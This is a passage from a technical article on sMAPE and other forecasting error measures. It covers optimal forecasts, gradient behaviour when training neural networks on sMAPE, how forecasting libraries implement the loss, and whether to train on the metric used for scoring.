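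They tested it on 6,000 series of weekly product sales and on hourly solar power. For the sales, they fitted two classical models, ARIMA and Holt-Winters, to 95 weeks of each series and forecast the next eight. ARIMA predicts from past values and past errors, and Holt-Winters tracks a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. For solar power, they trained a small neural network to forecast three days ahead. The table shows test errors for each training loss.

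| Training loss | ARIMA, sales: MAE | Holt-Winters, sales: MAE | Network, solar: MAE | Network, solar: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 43,200,000 | 231 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| MAAPE | 319,000,000 | 81,200 | 0.185 | 0.132 |
| MASPE | 4,660 | 8,780 | 0.123 | 0.121 |
| SMASPE, exact bounds | 309 | 179,000 | 0.109 | 0.098 |
| SMASPE, loosened bounds | 208 | 232 | 0.107 | 0.093 |

SMASPE with loosened bounds did well in every column, but the sales results are hard to interpret. An average error in the millions means that some fitted models diverged, so these numbers mostly reflect how stable the fitting was. With Holt-Winters, squared error gave stable models, with about the same MAE as SMASPE (231 against 232) and a slightly lower MSE, but SMASPE was about 9% better on MAAPE, a relative measure. The table has no naive forecast, so it's unclear whether any of the models was worth using.

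The solar result is stronger, since the network trained on SMASPE had a 35% lower test MSE than the one trained on MSE. But the MSE-trained network was overfitting, as its validation error rose during training. SMASPE may have helped mainly by preventing that, which earlier stopping or a regularised network might also have done. Solar power is also an easy case for zeros because the model can learn when night falls, whereas the shop doesn't know which days will have zero sales. Neither experiment trained a model on sMAPE or MAE, so they don't show whether SMASPE beats those losses.

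### The sparse-proof proposal

*Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) proposes the most recent fix, a measure for non-negative data that should handle both large values and sparse series. Smyl abbreviates it to msMAPE, the name Hewamalage and colleagues use for Suilin's formula, so a score labelled "msMAPE" is ambiguous without its formula.

Kolassa (2025) replied in the same issue of Foresight, calling for forecasters to simulate how an error measure behaves in a variety of situations. This is good advice for every measure in this section. For the two-valued product, a few lines of arithmetic show that a forecast of zero starts to minimize MAAPE when a third of days have no sales. A useful simulation would also vary the size of the non-zero sales and the treatment of 0/0, because both change the share of zero-sales days at which the optimal forecast becomes zero.

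### When squared error is the safer choice

Squared error is safer when a series has many zeros and decisions depend on the total, as with non-perishable stock. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend it for both training and evaluation on intermittent series, because absolute errors can favor models that always forecast zero. Squared error is also safer for data that cross zero. If values are always well above zero, the problems in this section don't arise, and the choice depends on the differences covered in earlier sections.

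The first drawback of MSE is that series with large values can dominate the loss. The usual remedy is to divide values by the input window's standard deviation, but this fails on intermittent data when a window contains only zeros. If the program adds 0.00001 to the standard deviation to prevent this, a sale of 10 units after such a window is rescaled to 1,000,000, and its squared error can outweigh the rest of the training data. DeepAR avoids this by dividing by 1 plus the window's average, which is never below 1 for nonnegative data.

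Squared error is also sensitive to outliers, such as a single very large order. Even without outliers, the mean of a very intermittent series is hard to estimate. If a product sells 10 units on 5% of days and none on the rest, its true mean is 0.5 units per day, but an average over 100 days has a standard error of about 0.22. A global model can reduce this noise by learning from many similar products.

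Finally, the forecasts can be hard to use. A planner who rounds a daily forecast of 0.4 to a whole number orders nothing, which brings back the zero forecast that squared error was meant to prevent. The planner should add up the forecasts over the delivery period before rounding. The model will also look bad if the company reports sMAPE. At p = 0.6, the forecast that gets total sales right has an sMAPE of 154%, compared with 80% for a forecast of zero.

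## Training a network on sMAPE by gradient descent

Training adjusts a network using the gradient of the loss, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each forecast. The gradient's sign shows which way a forecast should move, and its size determines how much that row counts in the update. As errors grow, the gradient grows under MSE and shrinks under sMAPE. Forecasting libraries compute the sMAPE gradient in two different ways, which lead a model to learn different forecasts.

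### How strongly each loss corrects a bad forecast

The gradient of squared error is 2(f − y), which is proportional to the error. For sMAPE, it is easiest to drop the percentage and work with 2r, which ranges from 0 to 2. If f and y are both positive, the gradient of 2r has size 4y/(f + y)², twice that of the slope of r derived earlier. The table shows both gradients for an outcome of 100.

| Forecast | Gradient of squared error | Gradient of 2r |
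|---|---|---|
| 50 | −100 | −0.0178 |
| 110 | 20 | 0.0091 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 19,800 | 0.0000039 |

The two columns are in different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The squared-error gradient is about 1,000 times larger at a forecast of 10,000 than at 110, while the sMAPE gradient is about 2,300 times smaller at 10,000 than at 110. In plain gradient descent, each step is the gradient times a fixed learning rate. If the steps are small, moving a forecast from 10,000 to 200 under sMAPE takes about 54,000 times as many steps as moving it from 200 to 100.

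Gradient descent corrects forecasts that are too low much faster than forecasts that are too high. When the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 have the same sMAPE term, but the gradient at 50 is four times as large. This imbalance disappears if the network outputs ln f and the program takes the exponential. The size of the gradient with respect to ln f is 4fy/(f + y)², which is 0.89 for both 50 and 200. It is still small for very bad forecasts, falling to 0.04 at both 1 and 10,000.

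The fading gradient is useful when the recorded outcome is wrong. If someone records sales of 100 as 10,000 and the model forecasts 100, the squared-error gradient is −19,800, which can ruin an update. The sMAPE gradient is −0.0004, less than a twentieth the size of the gradient from a 10% miss on sales of 100.

sMAPE gives a 10% miss the same score at any scale, but the gradient with respect to the forecast does depend on scale. For a forecast 10% too high it is 0.91/y, or 0.091 for a product that sells 10 units and 0.000091 for one that sells 10,000. A network that outputs forecasts directly in units would therefore get a much stronger signal from the small product. If the program multiplies the network's output by the series' scale, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the same scale, and the two products count equally. Rescaling is therefore worth doing with sMAPE too, provided that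 the program converts forecasts back to units before it computes the loss.

### Starting values and learning rates

Expected squared error has a single minimum, at the mean, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting value if the learning rate is small enough. Expected sMAPE can have several minima, and the starting value then determines which one training finds. With the outcomes of 1, 3 and 100 used earlier, a forecast that starts at 10 falls to 3 and one that starts at 20 rises to 100, with the dividing line at about 14.

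A new network often outputs numbers near zero. If nothing rescales them, the forecasts rise from below and can stop at the first minimum they reach, which is 1 in this example. Training on absolute error first, then switching to sMAPE, makes the result more predictable, but here it would leave the forecast at 3, which has the highest expected sMAPE of the three minima. Training from several starting points and comparing the validation scores is safer. These problems matter little when the uncertainty is modest and has a single peak, because expected sMAPE then usually has only one minimum.

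The learning rate also needs more care with sMAPE. Near the minimum, the gradient of squared error shrinks towards zero, so the steps get smaller by themselves. The sMAPE gradient still has size 1/y next to the outcome y and changes sign there, so with a fixed learning rate the forecast keeps jumping back and forth across the outcome. Absolute error has the same problem, and the usual remedy is to lower the learning rate during training. A high rate early on can also carry a forecast over the hump between two minima, in either direction.

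The company Nixtla gives similar advice for the Tukey loss, which is completely flat beyond a chosen error. The documentation of its NeuralForecast library recommends small learning rates and warns that training may have trouble converging when errors are very large.

*N-BEATS* used the Adam optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the loss by 2 or 200 makes almost no difference. This scaling also helps when every forecast in a batch is far too high, because all the gradients are then small, but it does little for one very bad forecast among many good ones.

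### Treating the denominator as a constant

Deep-learning software such as PyTorch computes the gradient by working backwards through the calculations that produced the loss. A programmer can tell it to treat a number in those calculations as a constant, ignoring how the number depends on the network. This is called stopping the gradient. When training on sMAPE, *N-BEATS* stopped the gradient in the denominator "to make training numerically stable".

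The reported loss is the same with or without this change. The gradient differs, because raising a forecast changes both |f − y| and the denominator, and the stopped version counts only the change in |f − y|. Its size is 2/(|f| + |y|). For an outcome of 100:

| Forecast | Full gradient | Denominator as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −0.0182 |
| 50 | −0.0178 | −0.0133 |
| 110 | 0.0091 | 0.0095 |
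| 200 | 0.0044 | 0.0067 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000039 | 0.0002 |

The first row probably explains much of the benefit. Every negative forecast of a positive outcome has an sMAPE term of 200%, so the full gradient is zero. Untrained networks often produce some negative forecasts, and the stopped version moves them up. It also corrects the forecast of 10,000 about 50 times as strongly as the full gradient does.

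The drawback is that the stopped gradient is the gradient of a different loss. For positive values, the function with a slope of 2/(f + y) above the outcome and −2/(f + y) below it is

2 × |ln((f + y) / (2y))|

A program that stops the gradient through the denominator trains on exactly this loss, although it prints sMAPE. For an outcome of 100, the loss is 0.58 for a forecast of 50 and 0.81 for a forecast of 200, though sMAPE scores them equally. The loss is at most 1.39 for a low forecast but has no upper limit for a high one. It therefore penalizes low forecasts less than sMAPE does.

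### Where the stopped version settles

Training settles where the expected gradient is zero. For positive values, with the denominator as a constant, this means

E[sign(f − Y) / (f + Y)] = 0

A few steps turn this into a statement about percentiles:

1. Multiply by 2f, which is allowed because f is a single number: E[sign(f − Y) × 2f/(f + Y)] = 0.
2. Replace 2f/(f + Y) with 1 + (f − Y)/(f + Y), which is equal to it.
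3. Note that sign(f − Y) × (f − Y)/(f + Y) is the relative gap r, so E[sign(f − Y)] + E[r] = 0.
4. For a continuous distribution, E[sign(f − Y)] is P(Y < f) − P(Y > f), or 2P(Y < f) − 1.

Therefore

P(Y < f) = (1 − E[r]) / 2

This forecast is below the median unless the outcome is certain, and the gap grows with the uncertainty. If the expected sMAPE is 12%, E[r] is 0.06 and training settles at the 47th percentile, a difference from the median that few users would notice. For the normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the forecast is about 98.

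For the lognormal demand with a median of 100, training settles at the 35th percentile, a forecast of about 73. This case has an exact solution. The weight 1/(f + Y) is the product of 1/√(fY) and a factor that depends only on the distance between ln f and ln Y. That factor is the same for outcomes equally far above and below the forecast on a log scale, so all the bias comes from 1/√Y. If σ is the standard deviation of log demand, MAPE's weight of 1/Y makes the best forecast the median times e^(−σ²), and 1/√Y makes it the median times e^(−σ²/2). On a log scale, the stopped version's forecast is therefore halfway between the median and the MAPE forecast.

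Expected sMAPE is 58.3% at a forecast of 100 and 62.2% at 73, so the reported loss of a model that starts at 100 would rise as its forecast moved down to 73. Early stopping on validation sMAPE may keep a version of the model from before the forecast reached 73, so the finished model can be less biased than the formula predicts. Without early stopping, the retailer with 1,000 such products would get a total forecast 47% below expected demand.

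Other distributions give larger differences. With equally likely outcomes of 1, 3 and 100, the stopped version goes to 1 from any positive start, although 3 has the lowest expected sMAPE.

Stopping the gradient also changes the effect of zero outcomes. A row with a zero outcome has no effect under the full gradient, but under the stopped version it pushes a positive forecast down with a gradient of 2/f, which grows as the forecast approaches zero. For the product that sells 10 units on 70% of days and nothing on the rest, the full gradient moves every positive forecast to 10, the best value. The stopped version does this only for forecasts above 7.5 and moves lower ones to zero, where the expected sMAPE is 140% instead of 60%. Near zero, the large gradients make the forecast jump between positive and negative values. Stopping the gradient may well stabilise training on positive series such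 as those in M3, but it can destabilise training on intermittent ones.

The stopped version probably also affects the combined N-BEATS forecast, which is the median of 180 models, a third of them trained on each of sMAPE, MASE and MAPE. On the lognormal example, training would push these three groups towards forecasts of about 73, 100 and 53, respectively, so the median would be near 73. With the full gradient, training would push both the sMAPE and MASE groups towards 100, so the median would be near 100.

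### What the libraries do

Darts, a Python forecasting library, has an option called block_denom_grad that stops the gradient through the denominator. Darts' *PyTorch Loss Functions* shows that the option is on by default, so the sMAPE loss stops this gradient unless the user turns the option off. A comment in the source code credits the N-BEATS loss file as its inspiration.

That file has spread further. The code for *AdaWaveNet* (Yu, Guo and Sano, 2025), a forecasting network built on TSLib, includes a loss file with the copyright notice of Element AI, the company behind N-BEATS. Its sMAPE function treats the whole denominator as a constant. Other projects that start from TSLib or the N-BEATS code probably do the same. (The comment in the file attributes the formula to Makridakis in 1993, but the code has absolute value bars around each term, as in Chen and Yang's version.)

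ETNA, another Python library, has its own sMAPE loss for N-BEATS, which lets the gradient flow through the denominator. Training "N-BEATS with sMAPE loss" on the same skewed data could therefore give forecasts near 73 in Darts and near 100 in ETNA.

PyTorch Forecasting also uses the full gradient. Its *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.metrics.point* sets the denominator to |y| + |f| + 0.00000001 and includes a warning that the loss assumes non-negative outcomes. The library's version of N-BEATS trains on MASE by default and logs sMAPE as one of its metrics, according to *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.nbeats._nbeats*.

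NeuralForecast is harder to classify because Nixtla's *PyTorch Losses* lists no option for stopping the gradient and no small constant. Its formula has no factor of 2, although the text gives the range as 0% to 200%. To compare the constant factors, the table gives the loss each program returns for a forecast of 200 and an outcome of 100.

| Program | Loss for f = 200, y = 100 | Gradient through the denominator | Small constant | 0/0 |
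|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts, default | 0.333 | Stopped | None | Set to 0 |
| Darts, option off | 0.333 | Full | None | Set to 0 |
| AdaWaveNet | 66.7 | Stopped | None | Set to 0 |
| ETNA | 66.7 | Full | None | Set to 0 |
| PyTorch Forecasting | 0.667 | Full | 0.00000001 | 0 |
| NeuralForecast | 0.333 by the documented formula | Needs a test | None documented | Needs a test |

The small constant prevents division by zero and does little else. If the outcome is 0 and the forecast is 0.1, PyTorch Forecasting's term is still 199.99998%, with a gradient of only 0.000002. Suilin's floor of 0.6, by contrast, changes the loss over a useful range of forecasts. TorchMetrics' *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)* describes a third approach, in which the denominator is the larger of |y| + |f| and a small constant.

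Darts, ETNA and AdaWaveNet's code divide first and then replace an undefined result with 0. This fixes the reported loss but not the gradient. When PyTorch works backwards through the division, it divides by the same zero again and gets NaN (not a number), which can spread to every parameter in the network. This only happens when the forecast is exactly zero, which is rare, but a program can cause it by multiplying the network's output by a scale of zero after an input window of only zeros.

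### Checking which version a program uses

A user can find out in a minute by asking PyTorch for the gradient at two forecasts. This code does it for Darts:

```python
import torch
from darts.utils.losses import SmapeLoss

y = torch.tensor([100.0])
for value in (50.0, 200.0):
    f = torch.tensor([value], requires_grad=True)
    SmapeLoss()(f, y).backward()
    print(value, f.grad)
```

For an actual value of 100, the default settings give a gradient of about −0.0067 at a forecast of 50 and 0.0033 at a forecast of 200. With block_denom_grad=False, the gradients are −0.0089 and 0.0022. Their sizes depend on whether the program multiplies by 2 or 200, but their ratio doesn't. If the gradient at 200 is half the size of the gradient at 50, the program stops the gradient in the denominator. If it is a quarter of the size, the program uses the full gradient.

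Two more inputs are worth trying. A forecast of −10 should give a gradient of zero under the full version and a negative gradient under the stopped version. Setting both the forecast and the outcome to 0 will show whether the program returns NaN.

Anyone who wants the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE should use the full gradient and start the network with positive forecasts of roughly the right size. A paper that reports training on sMAPE should state the library, its version and whether training used the full gradient, because readers can't tell from the formula alone which forecast the model was trained to produce.

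## Whether to train on the metric used for scoring

If sMAPE will decide how good a model looks, training the model on sMAPE seems the obvious choice. Economists have argued for matching the two since Clive Granger did so in 1969, as Hansen and Dumitrescu note in *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?* (2022). The argument rests on three premises:

1. The forecaster knows the metric before training the model.
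2. Minimising the metric on past data gives the best score on new data.
3. The metric reflects what errors cost the person who uses the forecast.

A company that acts on its forecasts needs all three premises, but an entrant in a forecasting competition doesn't need the one about cost, because the score decides the prize.

### Knowing the metric in advance

Competition organisers publish their metric, so entrants can train on it. Elsewhere, one forecast often has several uses. A retailer's warehouse may order stock from a sales forecast, its finance department may add up the same forecast to predict revenue, and a manager may track its sMAPE. For this reason, Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, called it impractical to match the training loss to the scoring metric.

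Gneiting advised announcing the loss or naming the property to forecast, such as the mean, but naming the property may not be enough. Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, argues that forecasters need to know the exact loss, because many losses are consistent for the mean and they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. In one of Patton's examples, the consensus forecast of US inflation from a survey of professional forecasters does slightly better on squared error than the consensus from a survey of consumers. The ranking reverses under a loss that penalises errors in one direction more heavily, although the mean is the best forecast under that loss too.

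Few people who ask for forecasts specify the metric they will use to score them. The Livingston survey, the oldest continuous survey of economists' expectations, just asks for "your forecast" of inflation.

### A different loss can win on the metric itself

A forecaster who knows the metric but has only 50 past observations can choose the forecast that minimises the metric on those observations. Alternatively, the forecaster can assume a shape for the distribution, estimate its parameters, and calculate the forecast that is optimal for the metric under that distribution. The usual way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable.

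Hansen and Dumitrescu prove that, if the assumed shape of the distribution is right and the sample is large, a model fitted by maximum likelihood scores at least as well on the metric as one trained to minimise the metric directly. Although the likelihood loss differs from the metric, it makes better use of the data.

The lognormal demand used earlier, with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of log demand of 0.8, illustrates this for sMAPE. Forecasting the median gives the lowest possible expected sMAPE, 58.3%, and a forecaster can estimate the median in at least three ways. The table uses standard large-sample formulas.

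| How the forecaster fits the number | Typical error of the estimate | Expected sMAPE on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on logarithms (maximum likelihood) | 11% | 58.8% |
| Absolute error | 14% | 59.1% |
| sMAPE | 16% | 59.3% |

Training on sMAPE gives the worst sMAPE of the three. The gradient of sMAPE is weak for outcomes far from the forecast, so training makes little use of them, although they help to locate the median in lognormal data. A forecaster who minimises sMAPE needs about twice as many observations to match the precision of the estimate from logarithms.

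The difference in score is only half a percentage point because the forecaster estimates a single number from 50 observations. With more parameters per observation, estimation error makes up more of the score and the choice of method matters more.

Hansen and Dumitrescu's simulations use the asymmetric LinEx loss. Applied to logarithms with its asymmetry set to 1, LinEx is the ratio loss y/f − ln(y/f) − 1 from the section on optimal forecasts, whose expected value is lowest when the forecast f is the mean. The simulations therefore compare two ways of estimating the mean of lognormal sales. The direct method takes the plain average, while the likelihood method estimates the mean and variance of the logarithms and converts them with the exp(σ²/2) factor. The table shows the extra loss on new data from the likelihood method's estimation error, as a share of the extra loss from the plain average's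 estimation error.

| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 90% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 35% |
| 2.5 | 42% | 22% |

They varied the asymmetry of the loss and kept the standard deviation at 1, which is equivalent to varying the standard deviation because only the product of the two affects the ratio. The plain average does badly on volatile data because it depends heavily on rare, very large values, and most samples contain too few of them. At a standard deviation of 0.8, their large-sample formula gives 94%, so the plain average is nearly as good.

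Estimation error can also make a correct model forecast worse than a crude one. In one of Patton's simulations, each value depends on the previous five. A model of that form, fitted by least squares to the latest 100 observations, had a higher MSE over 10,000 forecasts than repeating the last value. Its training loss matched the metric, but it had six coefficients to estimate, while repeating the last value requires no estimation.

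### When the distribution or the model is wrong

The likelihood method depends on its assumption about the distribution. For the 100 rows with outcomes of 1, 3 and 100, a forecaster who assumes a lognormal distribution and minimises squared error on logarithms gets a forecast of 11.6, with an expected sMAPE of 152%. The best forecast, 100, has an expected sMAPE of 100%. More rows wouldn't help, because the forecast would stay at 11.6. Hansen and Dumitrescu prove more generally that if a method converges to a different forecast from the best one under the metric, its total disadvantage grows in proportion to the amount of data.

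Mild errors in the assumed shape are harder to judge. When the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood method's large-sample advantage is about 13%. By Hansen and Dumitrescu's formula, that advantage disappears once the wrong shape biases the forecast by about 3% with 200 observations, or 1.5% with 1,000. When they simulated a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution that causes about this much bias, the Jarque-Bera test, a standard check for a bell-shaped distribution, detected the problem in only 19% of samples at either size. A forecaster who tests the assumption first would therefore usually miss an error large enough to cancel the advantage.

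The same trade-off appeared in forecasts of the volatility of financial returns. Fitting the model directly to the desired forecast worked better when the model was too simple, while the likelihood method worked better with a more flexible model.

A model can also have the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Patton shows that the choice of loss then has a much larger effect. In his example, the outcome is X² plus noise, where the predictor X has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, but the forecaster fits a straight line. The table compares the lines fitted with three losses, all of which are consistent for the mean.

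| X | True mean | Line fitted with MSE | Loss that stresses low forecasts | Loss that stresses high forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.25 | −7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3.75 | 9 |

If the forecaster had included X² as an input, all three losses would have produced the same curve, given enough data. With a straight line, the loss determines where the forecasts are accurate. The third line is exactly right at X = 3 and far off at X = −1.

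The best argument for training on the scoring metric is that a limited model has to be wrong somewhere, and training on the metric puts the errors where the metric penalises them least. The argument applies even when outcomes are symmetrically distributed. The mean and median are then the same, so MSE and MAE have the same optimal forecast, but Patton shows that they can still rank two imperfect models differently.

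He adds that training on the relevant loss isn't always best in small samples, because a slightly biased method with less estimation error can score better. A neural network trained on business data usually has an imperfect form and too little data, so the theory gives reasons both for and against training on the scoring metric. Both effects are hard to measure in advance, so it is worth comparing the two approaches on held-out data.

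### Whether sMAPE measures a real cost

Suppose the seller of the product with lognormal demand loses €1 for each unsold unit and €3 for each missed sale. The order with the lowest expected cost is then the 75th percentile of demand, about 172 units. The table compares this order with the forecasts that are best under sMAPE and MSE.

| Order | Best forecast under | Expected sMAPE | Expected cost |
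|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | sMAPE | 58.3% | €196 |
| 138 | MSE | 62.2% | €171 |
| 172 | The seller's actual costs | 68.9% | €165 |

The ranking by sMAPE is the reverse of the ranking by cost. A seller who trained on sMAPE to match a company target would pay 19% more than necessary, and one who trained on MSE would pay 4% more. If an unsold unit and a missed sale cost the same, as they did for the newsagent earlier, ordering the median, 100 units, would cost the least.

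Anyone who knows the per-unit costs of forecasting too low and too high can train on them directly with the pinball loss, which multiplies each error by the cost for its direction. The optimal forecast under this loss is a percentile of the distribution. If forecasting too low costs 3 per unit and forecasting too high costs 1, it is the 75th percentile, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

*Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, the INSEAD working paper that favoured sMAPE and MSE, judged measures by two statistical and two user-oriented criteria. Meeting these criteria is a reason to report a measure, but a measure can be easy to explain without closely reflecting what forecast errors cost anyone.

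Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2024), in *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms*, scored forecasts of hourly demand for a delivery company in 294 areas of the UK. They used squared error, sMAPE and an economic loss that penalises forecasts more when demand is higher than expected. Their method beat the alternatives on all three, so the choice of metric didn't affect which method won. An improvement of a few points of sMAPE can't be converted directly into pounds, so they compared monetary losses to work out what the improvement was worth. The differences came to as much as about £3 million a year.

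In other cases the choice of metric changes the conclusion. Davydenko and Fildes examined whether manual adjustments improved statistical demand forecasts. On average the adjustments helped if the cost was proportional to the absolute error, but they seemed to reduce accuracy by some traditional measures. A company relying on those measures might have stopped making adjustments that were saving it money.

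### Experiments that change the training loss

In 1988, Fildes and Makridakis saw little evidence that matching the loss to the metric would change how forecasting methods compare. Later evidence partly supports them. In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022), Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues tested on a large scale whether forecasts get worse when the fitting loss differs from the scoring measure, and whether the choice of measure changes the ranking of methods. They found only small differences between measures, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors.

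The result concerns average ranks, computed by ranking methods within each series and then averaging the ranks across series. This keeps a few large series from dominating the comparison, and their dominance is one of the main reasons MSE and sMAPE can disagree. Average ranks also ignore how much better one method is than another.

The theory predicts small differences for series that are fairly easy to forecast. If the logarithm of the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean is only 2% above the median, and forecasting the mean instead of the median raises expected sMAPE by about 0.08 percentage points, from roughly 15.9%. At a standard deviation of 0.8, the increase is almost 4 points. The differences can be far larger on intermittent series, where a forecast of zero may minimise one loss and a forecast of 4 another.

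According to Tyralis and Papacharalampous, when the distribution is skewed, a model trained on absolute error should beat one trained on squared error if the score is absolute error, and lose if it is squared error. If one paper scores only on absolute error and another only on squared error, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. For the same reason, Hewamalage and colleagues object to comparisons in which only the new method is trained on the scoring metric.

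Testing whether neural networks benefit from training on the scoring metric requires changing the loss while keeping the network fixed. Jadon, Patil and Jadon (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Regression Based Loss Functions for Time Series Forecasting*, compared 14 losses in one network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, on datasets covering electricity use, road traffic, grocery sales and financial volatility. They concluded that certain kinds of loss did well on all four datasets and make a reasonable default when the data distribution is unknown. They included MSE, MAE and MAPE but not sMAPE, so their results can't show whether training on sMAPE lowers a model's sMAPE.

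The 2025 experiments by Vanegas Arias and colleagues have the same gap, because they compared MSE with arctangent losses rather than sMAPE. Zang's experiment on Wikipedia page views, in which neither MSE nor sMAPE beat absolute error on logarithms, is closer to a direct test because sMAPE was the score. The result is only weak evidence against training on the scoring metric, since the network forecast poorly. There is little direct evidence comparing MSE with sMAPE, and one contest dataset from 2017 can't settle the question for current models.

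A good experiment would train the same network on MSE, MAE and sMAPE, from several random starting points, and score every version on all three. It would tune the learning rate separately for each loss and report which version of the sMAPE gradient it used. Without these steps, a poor result for sMAPE could come from unsuitable training settings and would be little evidence about whether to train on the scoring metric.

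### Forecasting the distribution, then choosing the number

A third option is to train the model to forecast the whole distribution of future values and pick the point forecast afterwards. The model can output the parameters of a distribution, fitted by maximum likelihood, or a set of percentiles, each trained with its own pinball loss. Some models produce random draws of possible future values.

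Suppose a model gives these ten draws for next month's sales:

5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 90, 95, 100, 110, 200

The optimal forecasts for different measures follow from the same ten numbers.

1. **MSE:** take the average, which is 700 / 10 = 70.
2. **MAE:** take the median. Any number from 40 to 90 is equally good, and the usual convention is the midpoint, 65.
3. **MAPE:** give each draw a weight of 1 divided by its value, then take the weighted median. The draw of 5 has 44% of the total weight and the draw of 10 has 22%, so the weighted median is 10.
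4. **sMAPE:** try each draw as the forecast and keep the one with the lowest average sMAPE.
5. **Missed sales three times as costly as unsold units:** take the 75th percentile. The eighth of the ten draws is the first with at least 75% of the draws at or below it, so the order is 100.

For sMAPE, it is enough to try each draw as the forecast, because the best forecast for a set of separate values is always one of them, as shown earlier.

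| Forecast | Average sMAPE over the ten draws |
|---|---|
| 5 | 139.8% |
| 10 | 118.6% |
| 20 | 98.6% |
| 30 | 88.5% |
| 40 | 84.2% |
| 90 | 75.5% |
| **95** | **75.4%** |
| 100 | 76.3% |
| 110 | 79.8% |
| 200 | 108.8% |

The best forecast under sMAPE is 95, because four draws lie close together between 90 and 110. The MSE forecast of 70 would score 80.0%, and the ordinary median, 65, would score 81.1%. If the company changes its metric or its costs, it can calculate a new forecast without retraining the model. Hansen and Dumitrescu consider this an advantage of the likelihood method, because a model fitted directly to one metric must be refitted for another.

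Ten draws keep the arithmetic short but are too few in practice. Their standard deviation is about 58, so their average has a standard error of about 18 units. With 1,000 draws, the standard error would be about 2.

Estimating the mean takes more care with percentiles than with draws. For the lognormal demand with a median of 100, the nine percentiles from the 10th to the 90th, in steps of ten, average about 120. This is below the true mean of 138 because the average leaves out the largest values, which lie above the 90th percentile. A model that outputs these percentiles gives a good median and, here, a good sMAPE forecast, but their average is about 13% too low for planning total stock. Adding percentiles such as the 95th and 99th helps if each is weighted by its share of the probability.

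The method also depends on the forecast distribution being right, which a modeller can check on held-out data. Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe simple checks of this kind:

- If the forecasts are means, the errors should average about zero.
- If they are medians, about half of the outcomes should be above the forecast.

A similar check for sMAPE forecasts of positive data, based on the condition derived earlier, is that the average of sign(f − y) × y/(f + y)² should be about zero. A forecast can pass its check and still be inaccurate. For example, a constant forecast equal to the long-run average passes the check for means but may be useless from day to day.

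Forecasting a full distribution still requires choosing a loss. Patton simulated daily share returns with a long lower tail and compared two distribution forecasts, a normal curve and the raw frequencies of the last 100 returns. The normal curve scored better when the score weighted both tails equally, but the raw frequencies did better when it emphasised large losses. If neither forecast distribution is correct, the better choice depends on which part of the distribution matters to the user.

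A simpler version works with an ordinary point forecast. The modeller trains on MSE, then multiplies every forecast by the constant that gives the lowest sMAPE on the validation set. For the lognormal demand, the best multiplier is 0.73, which turns the mean of 138 into the median of 100 and lowers expected sMAPE from 62.2% to 58.3%. One multiplier works for all series only if their uncertainty is similar. For a series whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2, the best multiplier is 0.98, and multiplying by 0.73 would make the forecast much worse.

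### Mixed losses

Some developers add two losses together. Kasprzyk, Pełka and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced N-BEATS for Mid-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting*, did this for N-BEATS*, a modified N-BEATS that forecasts monthly electricity use. Its loss has two parts:

loss = pinball-MAPE + 0.35 × normalised MSE

The pinball-MAPE part is a percentage error that gives forecasts above the outcome a weight of 0.65 and forecasts below it a weight of 0.35. The normalised MSE part is the squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes over the forecast period.

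The training data covered 35 European countries, and the test period was the 12 months of 2014. The table shows the full model, two versions with a changed loss, and the earlier N-BEATS model for the same task, which was trained on pinball-MAPE alone.

| Model | MAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS* with the full loss | 3.44% | 304 |
| Without the squared-error part | 4.25% | 322 |
| With a squared-error part that isn't divided by the variance | 4.50% | 332 |
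| Earlier N-BEATS | 3.78% | 309 |

Adding a squared error to the loss lowered the MAPE of N-BEATS*, even though the pinball-MAPE part is closer to the metric. This is evidence against strictly matching the loss to the metric, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Without the squared error, N-BEATS* had a higher MAPE than the earlier model, which also had no squared error in its loss. Kasprzyk and colleagues chose the weights of 0.65 and 0.35 for the full loss, and those weights may suit the reduced loss badly. With the full loss, N-BEATS* improved on the earlier model by 0.34 points, but part of that may come from changes to the network. It had the lower MAPE in 20 of the 35 countries.

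The optimal forecast for a mixed loss like this lies between the optimal forecasts for its parts, at a point that depends on the weights and the data. For the lognormal demand used earlier, the optimal forecast under pinball-MAPE with these weights is about 39, while the mean is 138. Monthly electricity use is much easier to predict. If the logarithm of the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.04, roughly in line with errors of 3% or 4%, the two forecasts would differ by only about 2%. The squared-error part therefore probably helped more by changing the training, for example by giving large errors a stronger gradient, than by changing the optimal forecast.

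Dividing squared error by the variance of the outcomes also changes which forecast is optimal, because that variance isn't known when the forecast is made. The resulting loss is the loss version of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, a score that hydrologists use for river-flow models. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, prove that its optimal forecast is a weighted mean that gives more weight to possible futures with lower variance.

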